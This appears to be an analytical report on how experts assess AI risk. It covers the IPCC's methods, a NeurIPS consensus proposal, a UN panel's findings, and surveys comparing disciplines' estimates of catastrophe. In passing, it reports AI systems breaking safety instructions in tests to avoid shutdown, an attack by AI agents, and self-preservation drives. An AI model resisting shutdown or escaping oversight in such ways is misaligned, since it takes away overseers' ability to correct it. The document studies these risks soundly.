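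The range of views among the contributors makes the established findings more convincing. The senior advisers included Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined the AI Impacts survey because he considered it slanted towards doom. Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Because people with such different expectations worked on the text, its agreed findings are unlikely to come from a single school of thought. However, the disclaimer means that none of them has formally endorsed those findings.

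The published list gives the writers' employers but not their disciplines. Of the 33 writers, 14 listed a university and four listed a research institute such as Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Another 13 worked for think tanks, non-profits and similar organisations, including one British government agency, and two were independent. None listed a company that develops leading AI models. A few writers' fields are well known from their other work. For example, Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are philosophers, and Stephen Casper is a computer scientist. The senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts. The report therefore draws on several disciplines, but counting the writers by discipline would require looking up each one's training.

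### What the climate panel does differently

People who design such reports often take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. The United Nations set it up in 1988, and it has produced six major assessments. As Bommasani describes the process, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a committee of scientists chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. Three groups of authors cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

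IPCC authors also rate the evidence for a finding and the level of agreement separately. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement can be low, medium or high. Together these ratings determine how much confidence the authors express, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. On a separate scale for probabilities, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

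Rating agreement and evidence separately would be useful for AI because experts can agree strongly on a claim with little evidence. The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, who all accept that an intelligence explosion is possible but describe the evidence as preliminary. Their agreement would be rated high and the evidence limited. The claim that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions in tests would probably score high on both scales, and the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity would score low on both. A reader who saw only the level of agreement could not tell the first two claims apart.

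This part of the IPCC's method could transfer easily to AI, since it requires only that authors explain their judgements in a standard way. The scale of probabilities would be harder to use. Climate scientists can often base a probability on measurements and on models tested against past climate. For human extinction from AI, authors would have to rely on personal estimates like those that surveys collect, and a word such as "unlikely" would make those estimates look better founded than they are.

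The IPCC's pace does not suit AI either, since it publishes a major assessment roughly every five to seven years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By September, Chan and colleagues described AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. The two groups probably used different standards of success, so the figures do not measure seven months of progress exactly. Still, many findings about AI would be out of date before an IPCC-style process ended.

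AI researchers also have less access to evidence than climate researchers, who can usually examine one another's data. AI companies first use their most advanced systems internally and decide what to publish about them. Much of the evidence on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals. Bommasani notes that the AI safety report's writers therefore have to judge for themselves which sources are good enough.

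Critics say that the IPCC's search for consensus leads authors to concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and to play down extreme ones. In 2007, for example, the IPCC's main range for sea-level rise left out rapid future changes in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists did not yet understand them well enough to estimate their effect. This problem could be worse for AI, because experts disagree most about extreme outcomes. An AI report limited to agreed findings could leave out the risks that governments most need to hear about.

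### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani wants AI researchers to build consensus themselves through NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He argues that a process must include many experts to be legitimate and come from a respected institution to be credible, and that NeurIPS meets both requirements better than any alternative. Political summits, by comparison, change direction when governments change. The American delegation, for example, spoke about the full range of AI risks in 2023 and about opportunity rather than safety in 2025.

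He suggests starting with small trials. A permanent working group could meet through the year and report at NeurIPS. The conference could also hold public debates, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and survey researchers before and after the event.

His examples of suitable questions are narrow. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good criterion for deciding which models the law should cover. Computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

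One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much for any of this to work. Bommasani accepts that the disagreement is immense. Some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but ordinary technology. He gives three replies:

1. People should try before deciding that consensus is impossible. Climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus only through sustained effort.
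2. People who disagree about fundamental questions can still find common ground. Those who worry about present harms and those who worry about future ones may both want better ways to measure what AI systems do.
3. Experts can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. According to the 2025 safety report, there is broad agreement that the danger of openly available models should be judged by how much risk they add to what already exists, even though experts disagree about how much that is.

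The first reply is the weakest, because climate scientists had decades of measurements as well as persistence. The other two are more convincing, but they change what the consensus would be about. Researchers might agree on which tests to run and still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, much as the two sides did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

That would still be useful, since a government can act on agreed tests without waiting for agreed forecasts. NeurIPS would be less suitable for questions that depend on economics, law or politics. Its membership has broadened, but most of its papers come from machine learning, so a consensus there would largely be that of one field. The conference also depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules, like those it already uses when reviewing papers, could manage this problem.

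### What the United Nations panel has produced

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel first met in person in April 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva that month. It plans shorter papers on particular subjects, and its next annual report is due for the governments' second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

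The members report that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. They found that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but do not say in their summary how likely this is. They also describe current harms, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, severe mental health incidents linked to AI systems that reinforce users' beliefs, and cyberattacks by criminals who use AI.

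The General Assembly asked the panel to document scientific consensus and disagreement. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said it included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The text represents a "broad consensus" of the members, and no member has to endorse every point.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that this smooths over disagreement that the panel should have made visible. They want it to state what counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority views, and use standard terms for confidence. They also criticise it for relying on evidence from AI developers after warning about developers who assess their own products, and for not publishing members' financial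 interests. (One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the United Nations advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

The criticism about disagreement is largely fair. If the panel leaves out a disputed finding, readers cannot tell whether the members argued about it, lacked evidence or never discussed it. But the panel had less than three months between its first in-person meeting and publication, and it can still explain its method in the 2027 report. Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the panel gives too little space to the harms of existing systems. The panel's summary, at least, covers several of these harms before it discusses catastrophe.

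The panel also shares members with the other projects. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel and co-wrote the September 2026 paper. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report, which names six of the September paper's 22 authors, including Bengio and Hinton, as contributors. This overlap is unsurprising in a young field, and dozens of other people wrote or reviewed the two assessments, but similar warnings in these four texts should still count as fewer than four independent sources.

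## How far views of AI risk differ between disciplines

People who assemble expert panels often want a mix of disciplines, partly because they expect an economist and a computer scientist to judge the dangers of AI differently. Few researchers have tested this expectation directly. Most of the surveys that seem to compare disciplines actually compare people who attended different conferences or work for different kinds of employer.

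A survey can record what people trained in, what field they work in now, or only which group they belong to. These often differ for the same person. Someone with a doctorate in philosophy may now do machine learning research at an AI company, and may have received the survey because they once attended a conference on superintelligence. If they give a high estimate of risk, their training, their job or their interest in superintelligence could be the reason.

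### Four groups from different meetings

Müller and Bostrom emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 for an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, and defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used a more demanding definition. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

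| Group | Answered | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 50% |

Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the last two "technical", and note that their estimates are far apart. But they also report that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences, one of the "theoretical" groups, did technical work. That group gave the highest estimate of all, so the gap does not show that only theorists worry about AI. Its members stood out because they wanted to build general intelligence directly and expected machines to move quickly beyond it. People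 who expect this have more reason to worry about a catastrophe, whatever their discipline.

The questionnaire also asked for each person's "main home academic discipline". Of the 170 respondents, 107 chose computer science, 20 philosophy, 14 psychology or cognitive science, 10 mathematics or physics, 6 other engineering and 3 biology or neuroscience. Nine chose another discipline and one chose none. Müller and Bostrom reported the risk estimates by group, not by discipline, so their results do not show whether the philosophers were more worried than the computer scientists.

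The raw answers are online, so other researchers could compare the average answers of philosophers and computer scientists, but the comparison would be imprecise. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, as they did among AI researchers in 2023, the difference between the averages for 20 philosophers and 107 computer scientists would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

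Those 20 people would not represent philosophy either. Many of them probably came from the first conference, which Müller had organised for people already interested in the theory of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of its main speakers and a longtime critic of AI researchers' promises, refused to answer the questionnaire. He called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether people with views like his were missing.

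The groups differed in more than discipline. The most cited authors were older and more senior than most academics, and many were American. The conference audiences knew the two men asking the questions. Some people belonged to more than one group and were counted in each. To isolate the effect of discipline, researchers would need to compare people from different fields who were otherwise much alike.

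### A gap between fields and the spread within them

Even with well-chosen samples, a difference between averages can mislead. Suppose two equally large fields answer the same question about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The mean is 10% in the first field and 14% in the second, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in each. A headline could accurately report that the second field's mean estimate is 40% higher, even though the gap between the means is small compared with the spread of answers within each field.

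To find out how much people's fields explain about their answers, researchers can split the variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean. One part comes from the distance between each field's mean and the overall mean, and the rest comes from disagreement within the fields. The overall mean is 12%, so each field's mean is two points away from it:

Between fields: 2² = 4

Within fields: 18² = 324

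Share explained by field: 4 ÷ (4 + 324) = 1.2%

A person's field therefore explains about 1% of the variance. Guessing 12% for everyone would typically be wrong by 18.1 points, and guessing 10% or 14% depending on the person's field would reduce that error only to 18.0 points.

A larger survey would measure the four-point gap between the fields more precisely, but field would still explain about 1% of the variance among individuals. With 1,000 people from each field, the margin of error on the gap would be about 1.6 points, so the gap would almost certainly be real. With 30 people from each, the margin would be about nine points, and the survey could easily miss the gap or show it in the wrong direction.

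The gap matters more when someone averages the views of a panel, because individual differences partly cancel out. The average of 20 people picked at random from one field would have a standard deviation of about four points (18 divided by the square root of 20). If there were many such panels, with half of the panels drawn from each field, field would explain about a fifth of the variance in their averages. A government that chose all its advisers from one field could therefore get a noticeably different average than if it had chosen them from the other, even though two advisers from the same field would usually disagree by far more than four points.

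The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much group membership mattered in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom do not give standard deviations for the catastrophe estimates. If the standard deviation within each group was 23 percentage points, group membership explained about 9% of the variance, and if it was 15 points, about 19%. In either case, at least four-fifths of the variance would have been within groups, even though the groups were partly defined by their members' interest in general AI.

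Computer scientists already disagreed widely about AI risk in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from that time by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who asked British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

### Economists and AI specialists

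The most careful comparison of two fields concerns economic growth rather than catastrophe. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. They chose economists by their publications, conference talks and university posts, which reflect current field. They chose AI specialists by employer, with 27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organisations, so this group included people who study AI policy as well as people who build AI.

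The experts first gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The experts then forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

| Forecast | Economists | AI specialists |
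|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress (middle half of answers) | 17% to 60% | 17% to 60% |
| Chance of moderate progress (middle half) | 32% to 65% | 30% to 60% |
| Chance of rapid progress (middle half) | 7% to 20% | 5% to 20% |
| Annual growth around 2030, overall (median) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth around 2050, overall (median) | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual growth around 2030, if progress is rapid (median) | 3.3% | 3.7% |
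| Annual growth around 2050, if progress is rapid (median) | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The two groups disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. They gave almost the same range of answers about how fast AI will improve, although the team had chosen only 24 of the 69 economists for their work on AI-related topics. Their economic forecasts differed most for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in about 13 at 5.3%.

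Karger and colleagues split the variance in long-run forecasts and found that most disagreement among experts came from different beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI. This contradicts an earlier argument that people disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress. They also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them.

The study's main weakness is its sample. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey, some of whom the team later excluded because they did not fit the definitions. The task took eight hours on average, so even at $100 an hour it probably attracted people with an unusual interest in the subject. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. The team adjusted for experience and location, but these adjustments cannot correct for economists who declined because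 they thought the subject overblown.

The result may not hold for forecasts of catastrophe. Everyone who forecasts growth can start from decades of official statistics, which brings their answers closer together. Human extinction offers no such starting point, and groups may differ more when each has to choose its own. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

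### Differences among AI scientists

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed scientists in the United States who had published academic articles in fields related to AI. The survey recorded research field, but the main analysis grouped the scientists by their opinions, using latent class analysis. This method looks for a small number of hidden types that would account for the patterns in people's answers, then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. Scientists from one field can therefore end up in several types.

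Bao found several types of AI scientist, who differed in how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The scientists saw about as much risk as the public did, but more benefit. Asking only whether AI does more good than harm could therefore make scientists look less worried than the public, when they were about as worried but more hopeful. Bao's dissertation dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so both groups' levels of concern may have changed since.

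Scientists who rejected the idea that "hard" sciences such as physics rank above "soft" ones such as sociology were more likely than others to want a wide range of people to help shape AI regulation, including citizens, users and civic groups. Scientists who had read social science research on AI were also more likely to want this. Reading the research may have broadened their views, or people who already held those views may have been more likely to read it.

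Bao also asked scientists how likely they were to use ideas from social science in their own AI research. Their answers depended on their views of social science and of working with other disciplines. Their guesses about how likely most AI scientists were to do so depended instead on how risky and how beneficial they thought AI was. Two computer scientists with the same training may therefore differ in how willing they are to learn from other fields, and a survey that recorded only their discipline would not show this difference.

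### National security practitioners

National security is a profession that people enter from many disciplines, including law, engineering and history. Of the 111 respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 87% had worked for the United States government, typically for ten years. More than half gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, 35% gave defence and 28% gave diplomacy.

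The institute found respondents through professional contacts and their suggestions, and 111 of the 350 people it invited completed the survey. Financial support came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

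When respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. The AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed also named malicious use more often than any other worry. People who build AI and people who defend against attacks put a similar danger first, though the second group was asked specifically about national security, which was bound to bring adversaries to mind.

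Security practitioners seem less worried than AI researchers about the most extreme outcomes. Most practitioners put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%, and 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. But most of those researchers were asked a question with no deadline, and disempowerment would not necessarily kill anyone.

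The security practitioners' answers show how much such details matter. Most of them put the probability of extinction below 1%, but their median probability that AI would operate "outside human control" within ten years was 33%. The difference between their answers to these two questions is far larger than most of the differences between groups. They may have taken "outside human control" to mean an AI system that escapes its operators for a few days, or one that nobody can ever stop.

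Respondents also disagreed widely around the median of 33%, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75% and clusters towards both ends. At the launch, one of the survey's authors said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), but a median of 33% does not support that claim.

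Respondents also disagreed about how much risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third said society should accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, 12% said 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Some respondents rejected questions about artificial general intelligence altogether because they thought companies used the term to attract investment.

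A clearer difference between fields may exist for biological weapons. In the survey's section on biological and chemical weapons, which was for people with relevant expertise, 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch audience that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. If she is right, people who study attackers worry more than people who know how hard the laboratory work is. But the evidence for this difference is one person's impression of her conversations, and nobody appears to have asked a comparable group of biologists the survey's question.

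The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before news of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. AI researchers had answered AI Impacts' latest survey a year and a half earlier. AI changed a great deal in between, so differences between the two professions' answers may partly reflect when they were surveyed.

### Mathematicians on opposite sides

Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 researchers and experts to estimate the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said nobody knew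 enough to give a number.

Three professors at one university are too few to show that mathematicians are unusually worried, and they may not have formed their opinions independently. A single additional answer could change their average substantially. If the three answers were 60%, 70% and 80%, a fourth mathematician who said 1% would reduce the average from 70% to about 53%. Averages also leave out people who decline to give a number, even though their uncertainty is a view about the risk.

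The mathematician Klainerman (2026), who studies the stability of black holes, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that people have widely exaggerated the danger of extinction. Many accounts of that danger depend on AI systems that improve themselves faster and faster without human help. Klainerman accepts that some systems already improve parts of their own software. But people set these systems' goals and decide how to measure success, and he thinks this is very different from a process that sustains itself.

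He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many parts of a living cell and reproduced some of its functions, but they have not assembled a cell that sustains itself, partly because reactions that work separately can interfere with one another. He also doubts that a system trained to reach a set goal could invent a new way of thinking, since nobody could have specified in advance a goal that would lead to calculus or quantum mechanics.

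The comparison with living cells is a useful reminder that working parts may not add up to a working whole. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because engineers designed computers and software and can change them at will, while chemists are trying to reproduce something that nobody designed. A catastrophe also might not require AI to improve itself without human help. Chan and colleagues' argument about an intelligence explosion, for instance, starts from AI systems that act as extra researchers. Klainerman himself says that errors and failures of control matter even when nobody intends harm, although he is more concerned about people who use AI to concentrate power or manipulate others.

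Klainerman disagrees just as strongly with another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman. In July 2026, Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, predicted that AI would surpass humans at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. He accepts that AI has solved some famous problems, but he thinks mathematics is mainly about creating concepts, with proofs as a way to test them. He therefore considers AI's success at proving theorems much weaker evidence of what it will do next than Tsimerman does.

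Both men are leading mathematicians, but they draw opposite conclusions from AI's success in mathematics. Klainerman gives no probability of extinction, so his view can't be compared numerically with the Chalmers professors' estimates of 60% to 80%. Still, these examples show that mathematical training does not lead to one view of AI risk, though they are too few to show how common each view is among mathematicians.

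### What a direct comparison would need

A proper test would put one precisely worded question about AI risk to random samples from several disciplines at the same time. It would record each person's training and current field, and ask how much they already knew about AI. It would also report the spread of answers within each discipline, so that readers could see whether the gap between averages was large relative to that spread. Karger and colleagues come closest on most of these points, but they asked about growth.

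The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to making the missing comparison. In the ninth wave, the institute asked all panel members how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The panel includes 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, most of whom are professors, as well as 76 people from the AI industry. In the first three waves, which did not include that question, the differences between these groups were statistically small.

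With a panel of this size, researchers could detect only a fairly large gap between fields on catastrophe. If answers within each field had a standard deviation of 18 points, as in the invented example, the difference between the computer scientists' and economists' averages would have a margin of error of about six points. Researchers would need roughly 320 people from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap.

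## Why a researcher's field may affect judgements of risk

When two fields differ in their average view of a danger, training is only one possible reason. Biologists might worry more than physicists about nuclear waste because biology teaches them how radiation harms living things. But people who worry about the environment may also be more likely to choose biology, and fewer biologists may work for organisations that produce the waste. At least five causes could lead the members of a field to judge a risk differently from other people:

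1. The field makes its members familiar with some dangers and arguments and leaves them unaware of others.
2. People who already hold certain views choose to enter the field.
3. Members of the field look for causes in a particular place. When an AI system does harm, a computer scientist may look for a fault in the system, a psychologist may study how people used it, and a sociologist may ask why an institution relied on it.
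4. Members of the field trust certain kinds of evidence, such as experiments, arguments or historical cases.
5. Employers and funders influence what researchers believe, or choose researchers who already agree with them.

Policymakers have reason to give a group's worry extra weight if it comes from knowing more, but not if it comes from worried people having joined the group. Surveys of AI researchers can rarely separate these two causes. Studies of older technologies are a better place to start because they recorded each scientist's field.

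### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental rules, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

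The sample was unusually good. In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report on what appears to be the same survey, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues explain that they chose members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science at random in Colorado and New Mexico. Both states have large nuclear facilities. About two-thirds of the 1,513 scientists in the sample replied, compared with 15% or fewer in the large surveys of AI researchers.

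Knowledge of radiation cannot fully explain the gap between the fields. Life scientists worried more about the environment in general, and whether it is acceptable to impose a risk without consent is a moral question. A difference in general outlook seems a more likely explanation, but the survey cannot show whether studying biology produces that outlook or attracts people who already have it. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or business clients.

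Political views could also divide the fields. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) suggested that some elite groups' concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. However, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology helped predict how state legislators judged the risk of nuclear waste, but not how scientists did. Other values may still matter. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and values influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Any forecast of human extinction from AI is at or beyond those limits.

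Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also tested people's knowledge of radiation, using three statements. Scientists answered 2.27 correctly on average and the general public 0.87. In every group, people with higher scores saw less risk in nuclear waste. But the correct answer was the reassuring one all three times: artificial radiation has not created new species, it affects the body in the same way as natural radiation, and the body can repair tissue that radiation has damaged. Someone who knew nothing about radiation but assumed it was fairly harmless would have got full marks, so the result does not by itself show that knowledge makes people see less risk.

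### Genetically modified crops and nanotechnology

For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists from ecology, conventional plant breeding, and molecular biology and related fields. Each scientist sorted 36 statements about genetically modified (GM) crops from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could put only one statement at each extreme, which forced them to decide what mattered most. The team then used statistics to find scientists who had sorted the statements in similar ways.

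Two perspectives covered 92% of the scientists sampled. Scientists who held the first were moderately negative about GM crops and stressed how much is unknown about their effects. Those who held the second thought the crops were useful and posed no unique risks compared with conventional ones. Every scientist employed in the GM industry held the second view, and no ecologist did.

Researchers may judge risk differently partly because their fields study different things. Ecologists study large systems over long periods, mostly outdoors, and they describe and explain more than they predict. Molecular biologists work with parts of cells and often aim to control them. Kvakkestad and colleagues distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where they know neither. A molecular biologist who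 concentrates on the gene inserted into a plant may think the risk can be calculated, while an ecologist who considers everything the plant might interact with may think that even the possible outcomes are unknown.

Funding also had a statistically significant effect, and the study cannot completely separate it from the effect of training. Everyone in the industry held the positive view and no ecologist did, so none of the ecologists worked in the industry, and the study cannot show what an ecologist at a seed company would have said. The team also recruited only a small number of people, through universities, research institutes and firms, so the sample may not represent any of the three fields.

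Maria Powell reported a similar division in 2007, based on interviews with scientists about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of millionths of a millimetre. Physicists, chemists and engineers who developed the materials tended to think they posed no new or serious risks. Toxicologists and others who studied effects on health and the environment were more inclined to see new risks or great uncertainty. The scientists' fields matched their jobs almost exactly. Toxicologists know more about how substances harm the body, but they are also paid to look for harm, while developers are paid to make the materials work.

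### Closeness to a technology

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argued that the people most certain about a technology are one step removed from producing the knowledge behind it. They include managers and users, who rely on the results but see only the finished product. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, and people further away, including opponents, are uncertain too. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle. The studies above might suggest instead that the people who develop a technology are the most confident about it.

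The claim is about confidence, and it doesn't predict how dangerous anyone will think a technology is. Someone one step removed from AI research could be very sure that AI is safe or that it will be catastrophic.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the idea, because AI researchers' hopes and fears were more varied than public debate suggests. But researchers could have different worries and each be certain about their own. The team also did not survey a group one step removed from the research, so they could not see whether uncertainty dips there. Only 5% of researchers answered "don't know" when asked which data companies should be allowed to train AI on, compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. That difference fits the rise in uncertainty at the far end of the graph.

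In the nuclear waste survey, 34% of the scientists said they were "very certain" of their beliefs about the risks of nuclear and chemical waste, compared with 48% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and 19% of members of business associations. This is the opposite of what the trough predicts if business people belong in the middle of the graph and environmentalists at the far end. But nobody measured how close any of these people were to the technology, and many of the scientists had probably never worked on nuclear waste.

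To test properly whether the trough exists in AI, researchers would need to ask people who train models, executives who sell them and officials who write rules for them for an estimate of risk and a range around it. If the trough exists, the executives or the officials should give the narrowest ranges.

### Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk

AI researchers might worry little about extinction because they have considered and rejected the arguments, or because they have never come across them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about the risks.

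Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference. He also wrote to doctoral students, professional contacts and other members of his Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals. For example, an AI system that manages a factory can't do its job if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it that aim. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. But his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

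The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with six of the statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
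| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
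| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The 77% (78% in the abstract) may suggest more agreement that catastrophe is a serious danger than there was, because 43% of respondents thought such risks were overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. They could do so consistently, because a person can think that others exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to guard against it.

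People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in the answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew the subject, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

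The evidence for this conclusion is weak. One problem is that the safety researchers are included. They know the terms and worry about the risks, and the figures that Field reports fit a group of only seven or eight people. On average, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the statement that risks are overstated. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among all the other respondents, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about:

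0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.18

Here 0.09 is the share of respondents who are safety researchers, 0.91 is the share who are not, and 1.19 is the standard deviation of the answers about overstated risks. On these assumptions, a few people would account for most of the −0.23.

Another problem is that Field asked whether respondents knew the names of concepts, and some may have known the ideas without the names. Most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but half expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, which is the main idea behind it. Safety researchers, academics and people in industry gave similar answers about self-preservation, but differed far more about whether people could turn AI off and how soon AGI might arrive. Not knowing the term may also reflect ordinary specialisation, since 43% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical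 risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

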